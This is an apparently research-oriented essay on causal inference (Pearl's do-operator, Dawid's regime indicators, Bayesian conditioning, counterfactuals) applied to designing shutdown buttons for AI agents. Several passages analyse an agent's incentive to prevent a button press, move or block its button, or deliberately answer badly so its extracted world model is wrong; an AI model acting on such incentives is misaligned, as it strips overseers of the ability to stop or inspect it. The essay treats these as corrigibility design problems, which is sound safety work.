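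Such an agent still has to get its causal knowledge from somewhere. Richens and Everitt point out that good training rewards do not help if the training data are compatible with several causal models. In the example with hidden danger, no learning method could reliably infer from the records alone what effect disconnecting the button would have.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables its utility depends on. This assumption suits an image classifier, but it excludes any agent that could tamper with its own button. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this restriction. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, where "mediation" means that the decision can affect those variables.

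### World models in general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead studies an agent that faces many goals in one unchanging environment and can affect its surroundings. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees all of them, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

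From such an agent's choices alone, one can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for n = 11 and about 0.07 for n = 101. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have learned more accurate models, although they may know little about rare events.

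The proof relies on which option the agent pursues when it is given an either-or goal. For example, suppose a robot can choose between two tasks that both involve trying a sticky door 100 times. It succeeds at the first if the door opens at most k times, and at the second if the door opens more than k times. The value of k at which the robot switches tasks is close to the expected number of openings, so dividing it by 100 gives an estimate of the probability that the door opens on a given try.

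Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model was still low and shrank roughly as 1/√n. They also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach with its first action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and shows that simpler goals, with two alternatives each, are enough.

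These models may lack the causal arrow that matters most for a shutdown button, the one between danger and the button press. If two variables change in the same time step, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next are almost always compatible with an arrow in either direction. If danger and the press occur in the same step, an agent could therefore pursue every goal perfectly without knowing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals.

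The 2024 result recovers such arrows, but it supplies probabilities, not the functions of a structural causal model. The probabilities are enough to compute the −1 and the average of −45 after a press, but not every counterfactual about a single case.

### Extracting a model and editing one

Both theorems show that an outsider could reconstruct a model by asking the agent enough questions. Deleting an arrow from that copy would not change the agent, so neither theorem gives a designer a model to edit. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

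A designer could still use the copy to check for dangerous incentives, or build a new planner around it. Richens and Everitt hope for something like this, because many proposals for safe AI need causal models that are hard to obtain. But the copy could be wrong if the agent deliberately performed badly on some of the questions, because that would violate the theorems' assumptions.

Studies of a network's internals come closer to editing. Richens and Everitt discuss a small language model that researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered it, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training data. The researchers could search for this representation because they knew exactly what an Othello board looks like, but nobody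 has such a clear template for a belief such as "the operator wants to stop me".

According to Richens and Everitt, larger language models had reached state-of-the-art accuracy on tests of causal reasoning by 2023, but researchers disagreed about how they did so and whether it was genuine causal reasoning. Today's models are much more capable, so these results are a weak guide to their abilities. Even a model that answers causal questions correctly may not contain a separate representation of the button that a designer could find and change.

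### Can a learning system restore a deleted node?

Holtman's planning model contains no operating mode, so nothing in it can switch the planned agent off. In an online discussion, a commenter asked how this could work for an agent that learns its model of the world from scratch. A designer might find and delete the node for "I get turned off", but the system could recreate it. The system might also represent the same idea in four unconnected ways, and the designer would have to find them all.

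Holtman replied that programmers write the key parts of the planning model by hand, including the part in which the planned agent chooses its actions. The learning system supplies only the function that predicts how the surroundings change. That function can include the physical button, and nobody has to find and delete a node in it, because the hand-written part ignores the button. This is safer than building a secret off switch, which a curious agent would probably discover.

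Certain mistakes in the learned function could bring the incentive back. In one of Holtman's examples, the function wrongly predicts that pressing the button will set off explosives and destroy the agent's paperclip factory. In another, half of its prediction assumes that the agent's real program, rather than the plan, chooses the action, and the real program does nothing after a press. The planned agent then expects a press to block half of its later actions, so it has a reason to prevent the press. Holtman thinks a good learning system is very unlikely to make such mistakes. If the learned function is exactly right, the agent has no direct incentive to protect itself from the button.

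One mistake of this kind seems easier to make than Holtman suggests. The real agent does nothing after a press, so its records include no attempts to run its motors with the button down. A function that wrongly predicts that the button cuts power to the motors therefore fits those records as well as the correct function does. An agent that plans with the wrong function will expect a press to end production, so it will want to prevent one. Programmers who never miss a danger leave the same kind of gap in their records. Designers could close the gap by running the motors after a press in a few random tests, or they could build accurate knowledge of the wiring into the function from the start. Holtman does recommend starting with a reasonably accurate function.

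The hand-written part must also connect to the right variables in the learned part. If the reward is supposed to count paperclips but depends on a learned variable that tracks something else, the agent will pursue the wrong goal. The connection is easiest to make for the agent's own operating mode, which its programmers created, harder for a button in the outside world, and hardest for people's wishes.

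### One cholesterol level, two risks

Even when the arrows around a variable are right, a causal model may not determine what happens if somebody sets that variable. In an invented example by Spirtes and Scheines, researchers find that total cholesterol predicts heart disease and recommend cholesterol-lowering diets. They do not know that total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

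Each component is either low or high. The total is medium if exactly one of them is high.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

Suppose HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL, independently, in 40%, and the overall risk is about 0.48. Among people who already have medium total cholesterol, the risk is about 0.61. But the risk under do(total = medium) has no single value, because it depends on how the total is changed. A diet that produces a medium total through high HDL reduces the risk to 0.1, while one that does so through high LDL raises it to 0.8.

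A randomised trial would not reveal the problem, because it would measure only the effect of the diet the researchers used and would not show that another diet would have had the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines think it is more honest to report both values, assign probabilities to the different ways of changing the total, or answer "can't tell".

An intervention can also be clear for one outcome and ambiguous for another. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total, so a medium total means a risk of 0.3 whichever diet produces it. But HDL also causes another disease, with a probability of 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low. The effect of a medium total on that disease still depends on the diet.

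### Gelman's doubt and Pearl's reply

Gelman has a similar reason for doubting that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. Setting the treatment to "drug" or "placebo" in a drug trial has a clear meaning, but setting a person's weight is less clear because there are several ways to lose weight and some are healthier than others. He thinks do(x) isn't always defined, not that conditioning can replace it. In a related argument in 2008, the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman preferred to attribute harm to things people can change, such as lifestyle or soda consumption, and not to obesity itself. Pearl's blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2015) disputes their argument.

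Pearl answered Gelman by pointing to his paper *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, and soon developed the argument further in *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019). The later paper treats do(x) as an ideal intervention that sets X exactly and has no side effects. Knowing the effect of such an intervention is useful even if nobody can yet carry it out. If an ideal change in cholesterol would barely affect life expectancy, there is little point in seeking better ways to control cholesterol. If a diet helps more than the ideal change would, much of its benefit must come from something other than cholesterol.

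The ideal effect also helps to predict the effects of real interventions. Suppose a diet lowers cholesterol by 20 units, each unit less adds 0.05 years of life, and the diet affects life expectancy in no other way. The diet then adds one year, although nobody can change cholesterol directly. Pearl had similarly argued, in the comments on Gelman's post *Causal mediation*, that researchers may want to know how much of a diet's effect on heart disease passes through cholesterol before they decide whether to develop a drug to control it. Gelman thought they would need to consider possible interventions on cholesterol and learn their effects from experiments, natural experiments or modelling assumptions.

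Pearl's reply works for a variable that acts as a single quantity, but not for total cholesterol in the first version of the example. Any change in the total is a change in HDL or LDL, so no ideal intervention could change the total alone. The solution is to include the components in the model and intervene on them. A commenter suggested the same to Gelman for weight, with diet and exercise as separate variables. Gelman's doubt is therefore a good objection to careless choices of variables, but it does not show that the do-operator fails for well-chosen ones.

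### Setting what the operator wants

The stop-button design from LessWrong intervenes on whether people want to stop the agent. Like total cholesterol, this variable can be changed in several ways that have different effects. An operator might want to stop a robot because of smoke, a false rumour or a change of values. Suppose an operator who has seen smoke presses the button 95 times in 100, while one who has heard a rumour presses it 40 times in 100 and otherwise phones a colleague first. If the robot always obeys a press, the probability of a shutdown under do(operator wants to stop it) is 0.95 if the intervention works through smoke and 0.40 if it works through a rumour.

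The difference can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent could move the button closer to the operator, losing 0.1 in ordinary utility, and a successful shutdown is worth 1. If an operator who has heard a rumour would press the closer button 80 times in 100, moving it gains 0.4. If the operator has seen smoke, moving it gains at most 0.05. The agent therefore moves the button if the intervention is read as the operator hearing a rumour, but not if it is read as the operator seeing smoke.

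If every way of producing the wish led to the same behaviour, the intervention would be well defined for shutdown, even if it were ambiguous for other outcomes, such as the operator's later trust in the robot. Otherwise, the designer has to replace the wish with more specific variables, such as what the operator has seen and believes, which requires a causal model of the operator's mind. A physical button is less of a problem, because a finger and a falling book close the same circuit. Holtman's operating mode is clearer still, because it is a value in a program and there is only one way to set it to "go".

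## Whether intervening can be reduced to Bayesian conditioning

Some statisticians have doubted that setting a variable, even one as clear as an operating mode, requires an operation other than conditioning. Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief. On their account, a rational person has one probability distribution over everything they are unsure of, conditions it on whatever they learn, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. If that account is complete, the do-operator is either a conditional probability in different notation or a mistake.

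Dennis Lindley, a pioneer of Bayesian statistics, questioned whether intervening requires more than Bayesian conditioning in letters to Pearl in 2000, after Pearl had sent him part of *Causality*. The letters appear on Pearl's blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*. *On causality and decision trees* (Lindley, 2000) discusses decision trees, which branch at decisions and at chance events. The decision-maker conditions each decision on what they know at the time and includes all the relevant uncertain quantities at each chance event. Lindley saw no need for anything beyond joint distributions and utilities.

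Suppose an engineer draws such a tree to decide whether to disconnect the robot's button. A day with a working button is worth 7.1. To value a day without one, the engineer needs a probability of danger, and the joint distribution of danger, presses and values contains two that could be used. Danger occurs on 1 in 82 of the days without a press and on 1 in 10 of all days. A day without the button is worth 8.66 at the first probability, so the engineer should disconnect it, but −1 at the second, so the engineer should leave it connected. The joint distribution does not determine which probability belongs on the branch.

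### One table, two decisions

Lindley had already met this difficulty in a 1981 paper with Melvin Novick about Simpson's paradox. Suppose 80 patients fall into two groups of 40, and half of all the patients take a drug.

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Group 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Both groups | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

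If group 1 is men and group 2 is women, a doctor should withhold the drug. It lowers the recovery rate in both groups, and looks good overall only because more men took it and men recover more often anyway. If group 1 is instead the patients with low blood pressure after treatment, and nothing else affected who took the drug, the drug helps people partly by lowering their blood pressure. Comparing patients with the same blood pressure leaves out that benefit, so the doctor should go by the overall rates in the last row and prescribe the drug.

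Lindley and Novick agreed that the right comparison depends on the story behind the table. They declined to discuss causation because they thought it was not well defined, and relied instead on exchangeability, roughly the judgement that a new patient is interchangeable with those in the record. In his letter, Lindley allowed that causation may enter when one uses data to assess the probabilities in a tree, and that Pearl's concept could conveniently replace exchangeability there. Pearl replied that it makes no difference whether the table records frequencies or somebody's beliefs. Beliefs about which events occur together do not determine what to believe about the result of giving the drug.

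### What Pearl kept of Bayesianism

In *Bayesianism and Causality, or, Why I Am Only a Half-Bayesian* (2001), Pearl recalls three arguments that made him a Bayesian in 1971: it is silly to ignore what one knows, it is natural and useful to express that knowledge as probabilities, and the effect of errors in one's initial probabilities will disappear as data accumulate. Thirty years later, he still accepted the first, doubted the second and considered the third false in general.

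Pearl objects that ordinary knowledge consists largely of causal facts, such as that mud does not cause rain, and that no distribution over the observed variables can express them. Adding the order of events does not solve the problem, as he shows with a switch and two lamps. In one circuit, the switch controls both lamps directly, and the first lamp lights slightly before the second because of where they are. In another, the switch turns on the first lamp, which turns on the second. The two circuits produce the same records, including the timing. But if someone stops the first lamp from lighting, the second lamp stays dark only in the second circuit.

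The records in which nobody noted danger show why the third argument can fail. Given those records, a day with the button disconnected is worth 8.9 − 19.8q, where q is the share of button-press days that were dangerous. A Bayesian who expects q to be 0.5 values such a day at −1, and one who expects 0.1 values it at 6.92. If their beliefs about q do not depend on the quantities the records measure, a million more days of the same records will not change the gap between their estimates.

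A Bayesian can still assign probabilities to causal models. Suppose the engineer assigns equal probability to a first model, in which danger causes button presses, and a second, in which a badly wired button causes danger. The expected value of a day with the button disconnected is halfway between −1 and 8.66, or 3.83. Ordinary records never change the even odds, because both models fit them equally well. But suppose the engineer disconnects the button for a day and the robot runs into danger. That outcome had a probability of 0.1 under the first model and 0.012 under the second, so by Bayes' rule the probability of the first model rises to 0.89. The engineer learns entirely by conditioning, but this works only because each model already includes a prediction about what happens when somebody disconnects the button.

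Pearl's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about distributions over the observed variables. He accepts that one could translate a causal diagram into probability statements by adding hypothetical variables, such as "the disease this patient would have had without the symptoms". But he objects that people find such statements much harder to judge than the simple statement that symptoms do not cause diseases.

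### Lindley's partial agreement

A few days later, in *On causality and decision trees (cont.)*, Lindley (2000) accepted Pearl's point about decision trees, which he said he had not appreciated before. He wrote that it is easy to see which probabilities a tree requires but not so easy to see how to assess them. He still did not follow how causality completely resolved the problem, and added that exchangeability did not resolve it either.

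Pearl's reply to Lindley gives Bayesians two reasons to use causal diagrams. The first is that a diagram avoids the need to store many separate distributions. Any set of variables allows many decision trees, depending on which variables someone sets and which are left to chance. In the robot's model, one can leave danger and the button alone or fix each at one of two values, and leave the day's value alone or fix it at one of three. That makes 3 · 3 · 4 = 36 combinations. A causal diagram and one joint distribution are enough to produce the distributions for all of them.

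The second reason is coherence, the Bayesian requirement that a person's probabilities fit together. By the consistency rule, P(y | do(x)) must be at least P(x, y) for any x and y. Nobody presses the button on 81% of days that are worth 10 and 1% that are worth −100. With the button disconnected, the probability of a day worth 10 must therefore lie between 0.81 and 0.99, which puts the average between −10.9 and 8.9. The same limits follow from the records without danger. Coherence rules out some beliefs about interventions, but it doesn't require the average to be −1.

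Lindley was less comfortable with structural equations. In September, Lindley (2000) wrote in *Reciprocal links in structural equations* that description by equations still perplexed him, and that he did not see how there could be two links between the same variables. If x and y each have two possible values, stating both p(x | y) and p(y | x) takes four numbers, while the joint distribution needs only three, so the four may be inconsistent. Pearl answered that this is why statisticians' graphical models contain no loops, though economists' models do. The objection does not affect the robot's model, which has no loops. Lindley was more hopeful about causal mechanisms in general, and Pearl quotes him as remarking privately that they "may be easier to come by than one might initially think".

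### A variable that records who set the button

The statistician Philip Dawid has developed a framework that gives Bayesians nearly everything they ask for. It adds to the model a regime indicator F, which records how the button's state is determined. For the robot, F is "idle" when the programmers decide whether to press the button, "set to 0" when an outside force holds it unpressed, and "set to 1" when one holds it pressed. Pearl's early papers contained a similar variable. Dawid's version states causal assumptions as ordinary conditional independences involving F, without the do-operator or counterfactuals.

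The danger-and-button example needs two such assumptions:

1. Danger is independent of F. It is equally likely whether the programmers control the button or something holds it in place.
2. Given the danger and the button's position, the day's value is independent of F. An unpressed button has the same consequences however it came to be unpressed.

Observing an unpressed button while the programmers control it gives

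E(V | B = 0, F idle) = 8.66, as before.

For a button that something holds unpressed, one splits the expectation by danger:

E(V | F set to 0) = Σ P(d | F set to 0) · E(V | d, B = 0, F set to 0).

The first assumption allows replacing "set to 0" with "idle" in the first factor, and the second allows the same replacement in the second factor. Everything on the right-hand side now comes from ordinary days. This is the adjustment formula, and it gives −1. Both results are conditional expectations, and they differ because they condition on different things.

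Glymour and Meek had made a similar proposal in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994). They distinguish conditioning on an event E from conditioning on I, an action to bring E about. For example, E could be "the button is unpressed" and I could be "an engineer has disconnected the button". Hausman (2010) makes the same distinction in *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities*, and adds that conditioning takes the probability distribution as given while intervening changes it. In Dawid's framework, F selects the distribution, and the remaining calculation is ordinary conditioning.

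Leaving F out of the condition leads to errors. Suppose an engineer secretly disconnects the button on one day in ten, chosen at random. Somebody who sees an unpressed button and doesn't know about the engineer should expect (0.9 · 7.1 + 0.1 · (−1)) / (0.9 · 0.82 + 0.1) = 7.51, which is wrong for both regimes. F is a label for the situation one wants to know about, not a random variable, so the framework does not require a probability for the engineer's decision.

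The do-operator is now just notation for a condition on F. The causal knowledge is in the assumptions about F, which records from ordinary days can't confirm. The next table changes only these assumptions and keeps the joint distribution of danger, presses and values the same.

| Causal story | What is independent of F | E(V &#124; F set to 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger affects the button, and both affect the day's value | Danger; the day's value, given danger and button | −1 |
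| The button affects danger, and both affect the day's value | Danger, given the button; the day's value, given danger and button | 8.66 |
| The day's value affects the button, and both affect danger | The day's value | 7.1 |

The last story is absurd, since the value of the day depends on what happens after the press. But the probabilities fit all three stories, so ruling out the last one requires knowledge of robots.

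Agents with fixed weights have the same indifference to the button and make the same bad bets in either notation. Their score is a weighted sum of two interventional expectations, which one can write without the do-operator as E(U₀ | F set to 0, π) and E(U₁ | F set to 1, π).

### Pearl and Shpitser on Dawid's framework

Dawid set out the framework in full in 2021, and the *Journal of Causal Inference* published comments on it the following year. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, agrees that the regime indicator can do everything the do-calculus can, but denies that it removes the need for causal diagrams. His example has three variables connected in the same way as danger, button and value. If all the arrows are reversed, the diagram can have the same probabilities, but a different variable becomes independent of F, as in the last row of the table. One therefore has to know the direction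 of the arrows before writing down the correct assumptions about F.

Dawid sees the dependence the other way round. In his 2021 paper, he argues that Pearl's diagrams are another way of drawing a particular kind of diagram with regime indicators, and so need the same strong assumptions. The two agree on the mathematics but disagree about which judgement comes first. Pearl appeals to how people store knowledge. After 37 years with Dawid's notation, he still can't tell whether a list of independences has left something out, but he never doubts that a diagram represents what he knows. He reads an arrow as "listens to", meaning that one variable takes its value partly from another, whether or not anyone could set either one. For example, he sees no need to imagine an intervention on the moon to say that it causes tides.

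Either starting point works for a physical button, but Dawid's has a practical advantage for a variable such as the operator's wish to stop the robot. Drawing an arrow from the wish to the button does not prompt a designer to ask what sets the wish. A designer who writes "F set to 1" for the wish has to describe the regime in which something sets it, and will then notice that setting it with smoke and setting it with a rumour are different regimes.

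Shpitser (2022), in *Comment on: "Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality"*, approves of a framework in which only some variables can be set, and shows that this restriction is less limiting than one might expect. In one of his examples, a hidden factor influences both a treatment and its outcome, and the treatment affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate variable. The usual derivation of the treatment's effect also intervenes on the intermediate variable, but Shpitser reaches the same formula without assuming that such an intervention is possible. Under the same conditions, a designer could work out how an alarm affects shutdowns through the operator's wishes without defining what it means to set a wish. Shpitser adds that such derivations are not obvious in general.

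He also questions Dawid's focus on decisions, because many scientific studies aim to establish a relationship rather than inform a particular choice. This objection matters less for an agent that has to decide what to do about its button.

According to Pearl, the most important limit of regime indicators is that they can represent interventions but not counterfactuals. They can't express the probability that one event caused another, some questions about what is best for one individual, or much of the analysis of direct and indirect effects. Dawid, who published separate responses to Pearl and Shpitser in the same issue of the journal, has long distrusted counterfactuals and would hardly consider their absence a loss.

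Dawid's framework has no single-case counterfactuals, but it can still express the correction term that stops an agent from managing the news, provided the term is an average over all presses after a given action. The framework includes what Shpitser calls an intention-to-treat variable, the treatment someone would receive if nobody interfered. For the robot, this is whether the programmers try to press the button, which one can observe even if the button is disconnected. If danger and attempted presses are jointly independent of F, then E(V | attempted press, F set to 0) is −45, the same average that Pearl's three steps gave for days with a press. An engineer could measure it by secretly disconnecting the button and recording what happens when the programmers push it.

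Conditioning on the indicator can't express some other quantities. One is the probability that programmers who pressed under danger would have pressed on the same day without the danger, which was 0 in one version of the example and one in nine in another. Others are path-specific objectives that depend on how loyal the same user would be after two different sets of posts.

The intention variable needs careful handling because some independences hold in one regime and fail in another. For example, an attempted press is strong evidence that the robot's power is off while the button works, but it is no evidence of that when something holds the button unpressed.

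### An agent's own act as evidence

An engineer who disconnects a button from outside the system fits the "set to 0" regime well. But an agent choosing its own action is part of the system, and its choice may be evidence about conditions that influenced that choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, which in Pearl's notation is the action that maximizes E(U | do(a)).

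Pearl's reply to Lindley includes an example from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which patients avoid the doctor to make it less likely that they are seriously ill. To put numbers on it, suppose one person in ten is ill. Ill people see the doctor nine times in ten, and healthy people one time in ten. The illness causes a loss of 20 with treatment and 100 without, and a visit causes a loss of 1.

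| Action | Expected utility given the action | Expected utility under do(action) |
|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −11 | −3 |
| Stay at home | −1.22 | −10 |

Half of the people at the doctor's surgery are ill, compared with 1 in 82 of those at home, so conditioning favors staying at home. But staying at home doesn't cure anyone, so the probability of illness is 0.1 whether we intervene to send a person to the surgery or to keep them at home, and the visit is worth making.

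Conditioning and intervening agree if the patient knows enough about the reasons for the choice. Suppose illness influences visits only through pain, and this patient is in pain, which raises the probability of illness to 0.3. Whether the patient goes or stays is no further evidence of illness, so going is worth −7 and staying −30 by either method. The second rule of the do-calculus covers such cases.

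In Newcomb's paradox, which Pearl mentions in the same reply, such knowledge is not available. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. An agent that conditions on its act takes only the closed box, because agents who do this usually get the million. An agent that treats its act as an intervention takes both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and the open box adds a thousand dollars either way.

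Glymour and Meek consider much of this debate misplaced because it depends on whether one conditions on the act as an ordinary event or on an intervention that brings the act about. Hitchcock (2016) returns to their proposal, reports that one of its lessons is that causal decision theory should be understood in terms of interventions, and extends the analysis to crystal balls and time travellers. Their distinction clarifies what each side calculates, but it does not establish that an agent's choice is an intervention. For that, the choice must be independent of whatever else influences the outcome, as danger was independent of F, and the predictor was built to break this independence.

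An AI agent could easily face a predictor, because its programmers can read its code. Suppose they read it in the evening and post guards if they expect the agent to block its button the next day. An agent that models blocking as an intervention made in the morning treats the number of guards as unrelated to its choice, and will underestimate how many it meets. The designer can fix the model by intervening earlier, on the agent's program or policy, and drawing an arrow from there to the guards. An agent that compares policies in this model expects guards if it adopts a policy of blocking. The fix still uses the do-operator, but the designer has to know that the programmers read the code.

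### Counterfactuals made from dice

Holtman, who builds his planning models on Pearl's counterfactuals, observes that many researchers on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, took a different approach. After *Corrigibility* suggested counterfactual reasoning for stop buttons in 2015, several of them tried to define counterfactuals that explicitly differed from Pearl's, often using Bayesian updates. Holtman found their discussions interesting but sometimes confusing. He suggests they took this approach because Pearl wrote mainly for professional statisticians, and because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers led the work on *Corrigibility*, preferred to look for breakthroughs where mainstream academics were not looking.

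An agent can use Taylor's hidden die, from 2016, with only chance events and conditioning. One side of the die keeps the button unpressed, one presses it, and one leaves it to people. These are Dawid's regimes "set to 0", "set to 1" and "idle", except that a physical process selects the regime and each has a probability. For the danger-and-button robot, conditioning on the side that keeps the button unpressed gives an average of −1, without any do-operator.

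The result depends on the die. Suppose the designers instead use a relay that sometimes sticks, holding the button unpressed for the day. It sticks on 1 in 1,000 safe days and 3 in 1,000 dangerous ones, because danger often involves heat. A quarter of the days with a stuck relay are then dangerous, and conditioning on a stuck relay gives 0.25 · (−100) + 0.75 · 10 = −17.5. This is the correct expected value for days with a stuck relay, but it is no longer the expected value of holding the button unpressed. Dawid's first assumption has failed, because danger is not independent of what holds the button in place.

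## Whether beliefs about single-case counterfactuals can be justified

Two decades before his full account of regime indicators, Dawid (2000) argued in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* that nobody can check counterfactuals against data, and that they are unnecessary for working out the likely effects of a treatment.

### Two questions about aspirin

Dawid distinguishes questions about the "effects of causes", such as whether aspirin will help a headache, from questions about the "causes of effects", such as whether aspirin was the reason a headache went away. To advise somebody with a headache, one needs to know only how often headaches go away with aspirin and how often they go away without it. The question of why somebody recovered requires knowing how many of those who recovered with aspirin would have recovered anyway.

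Dawid's argument about that last number has four steps:

1. Each person either takes the aspirin or does not, so nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same headache.
2. Data can therefore show how common recovery is with aspirin and how common it is without, but not how the two outcomes go together in one person (their joint distribution).
3. If no observation could distinguish two models, they should lead to the same conclusions. Dawid calls this requirement Jeffreys's law.
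4. Two models can agree on both recovery rates and differ in the joint distribution. A conclusion that depends on the joint distribution is therefore arbitrary.

Dawid also objects on metaphysical grounds. A model that gives each person a fixed pair of outcomes implies that their reaction to the drug is settled before they take it, which he calls fatalistic. Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, connects this objection to a principle called conditional excluded middle, which says that either the patient would recover if treated or the patient would not recover if treated. Lin explains that, for Dawid, if recovery is partly random, there is no single result that treatment would have had. Lin defends the principle by arguing that a causal framework honoured by the 2021 Nobel Prize in Economics seems to need it.

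Dawid does not dismiss questions about the causes of effects. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) accepts that answering them requires counterfactuals, and argues that further structure in a problem can reduce the arbitrariness but generally cannot eliminate it. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he says that structural causal models work fine for the effects of causes but involve "too many ambiguities" for the causes of effects.

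### Two wirings for one lamp

An example with two switches and a lamp proves the central point. Each evening, somebody sets the switch at the foot of a staircase, and that switch then locks until morning. Upstairs, behind a locked door, a device sets the other switch by tossing a fair coin. B is 1 if the downstairs switch is up, U is 1 if the upstairs switch is up, and V is 1 if the lamp is lit. B and U are independent.

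In the dummy model, the downstairs switch is not connected to anything, so V = U. In the two-way model, the lamp is lit exactly when the switches differ, as in many stairwells.

| U | B | V, dummy model | V, two-way model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, the lamp is lit on half the evenings when the switch is down and half the evenings when it is up, whether one observes the switch or sets it. Setting the lamp's state directly, for example by removing the bulb, has no effect on the switch in either model. The two models therefore make the same predictions for every observation and every intervention, as long as nobody can see or touch the upstairs switch.

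Suppose that one evening the downstairs switch is up and the lamp is lit. In the dummy model, U must be 1, so the lamp would also have been lit with the switch down. In the two-way model, U must be 0, so the lamp would have been dark. Pearl's three steps give definite but opposite answers in the two models. If a fraction λ of evenings follow the dummy model and the rest the two-way model, the probability that the lamp would still have been lit is λ, which can take any value from 0 to 1.

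### What "almost always" means

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022), Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved that such disagreements are the norm. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns Pearl's levels of association, intervention and counterfactuals. For almost every structural causal model, another model gives the same answers to every question on one level but a different answer to some question on the level above. Knowing every association therefore almost always leaves some interventional question open, and knowing the result of every possible experiment almost always leaves some counterfactual question open.

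"Almost" here means that exceptions exist but have measure zero in the space of all models, just as a line has no volume. The lamp example shows why. In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, his reply to Dawid, Pearl (2000) points out that a yes-or-no outcome can depend on a yes-or-no treatment in only four ways. On any given evening, the lamp is dark in both switch positions, lit in both, lit only with the switch up, or lit only with it down. A model assigns a probability to each of these four ways, and the possible assignments fill a tetrahedron with one way at each corner.

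Experiments measure the probability that the lamp is lit with the switch up and the probability that it is lit with the switch down. These two probabilities determine all four only if the lamp is certain to be lit, or certain to be dark, in one of the switch positions. Such cases lie on four of the tetrahedron's six edges, and a point chosen at random from it has zero probability of landing on an edge.

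But engineers do not choose their systems at random, and a good shutdown button is one of the theorem's exceptions. In the danger-and-button model, every day with a press is worth 0, so there is only one way to combine the day's value with a press and its value without one. Many individual counterfactuals also remain answerable under the theorem, such as the average value of −45 that days with a press would have had without one.

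### Replies to Dawid

In a comment published with Dawid's paper in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, Pearl argues that Dawid's warning is either empty or self-contradictory. He reasons that mistakes in the assumptions behind a conclusion do no harm if the conclusion has no practical consequences. If it does have consequences, people can test the assumptions by checking whether decisions based on them turn out to be correct.

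Pearl proposes that researchers could test the aspirin question by following people through several headaches to see whether those who recovered after taking aspirin once are more likely than average to benefit from it next time. The test assumes that a person's relevant characteristics stay the same, which he considers testable in principle.

Such a test would work for the lamp if the device had tossed the coin only once, when the house was built. A few evenings with the switch in different positions would then reveal the wiring, because the lamp would never change in the dummy model and would change whenever the switch did in the two-way model. But if the device tosses the coin every evening, the evenings will look the same in both models, however many we observe. Pearl's test therefore works for stable traits but not for chance events that occur only once.

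Statisticians also disagree about whether repeated tests on one person count as a single case. A commenter on the blog post *epidemiologist donna spiegelman sez sutva is mostly not necessary* (2026) quotes a textbook by Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin, who consider it a fundamental mistake to treat the same object at different times as the same unit. Someone objects in reply that generalising from one person to another also requires assumptions.

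Pearl's claim that consequences make a conclusion testable seems too strong. Suppose a court has to decide whether a drug killed a patient. The verdict has large consequences, but nobody will ever observe what would have happened to the patient without the drug. Similarly, an agent whose reward depends on a single-case counterfactual acts on the answer, but no later event shows whether the answer was right.

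Pearl is more persuasive when he argues that statisticians should restrict the questions they ask rather than the models they use. Negative numbers are useful in calculations even though nobody can observe a negative quantity of anything by itself. He compares Dawid's restrictions to banning division to prevent division by zero. Dawid's rule, however, counts only against conclusions on which the lamp's two models differ. They agree about how often the lamp is lit, so the rule would have allowed anyone to use them to predict that.

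In their *Comment*, Robins and Greenland (2000) object that Dawid concentrated on randomised experiments in which everybody takes the treatment they were assigned. They argue that other studies require counterfactuals or something logically equivalent. This objection is now somewhat weaker, because Dawid has since extended his framework. Pearl conceded in 2022 that the framework can handle experiments in which people do not take their assigned treatment.

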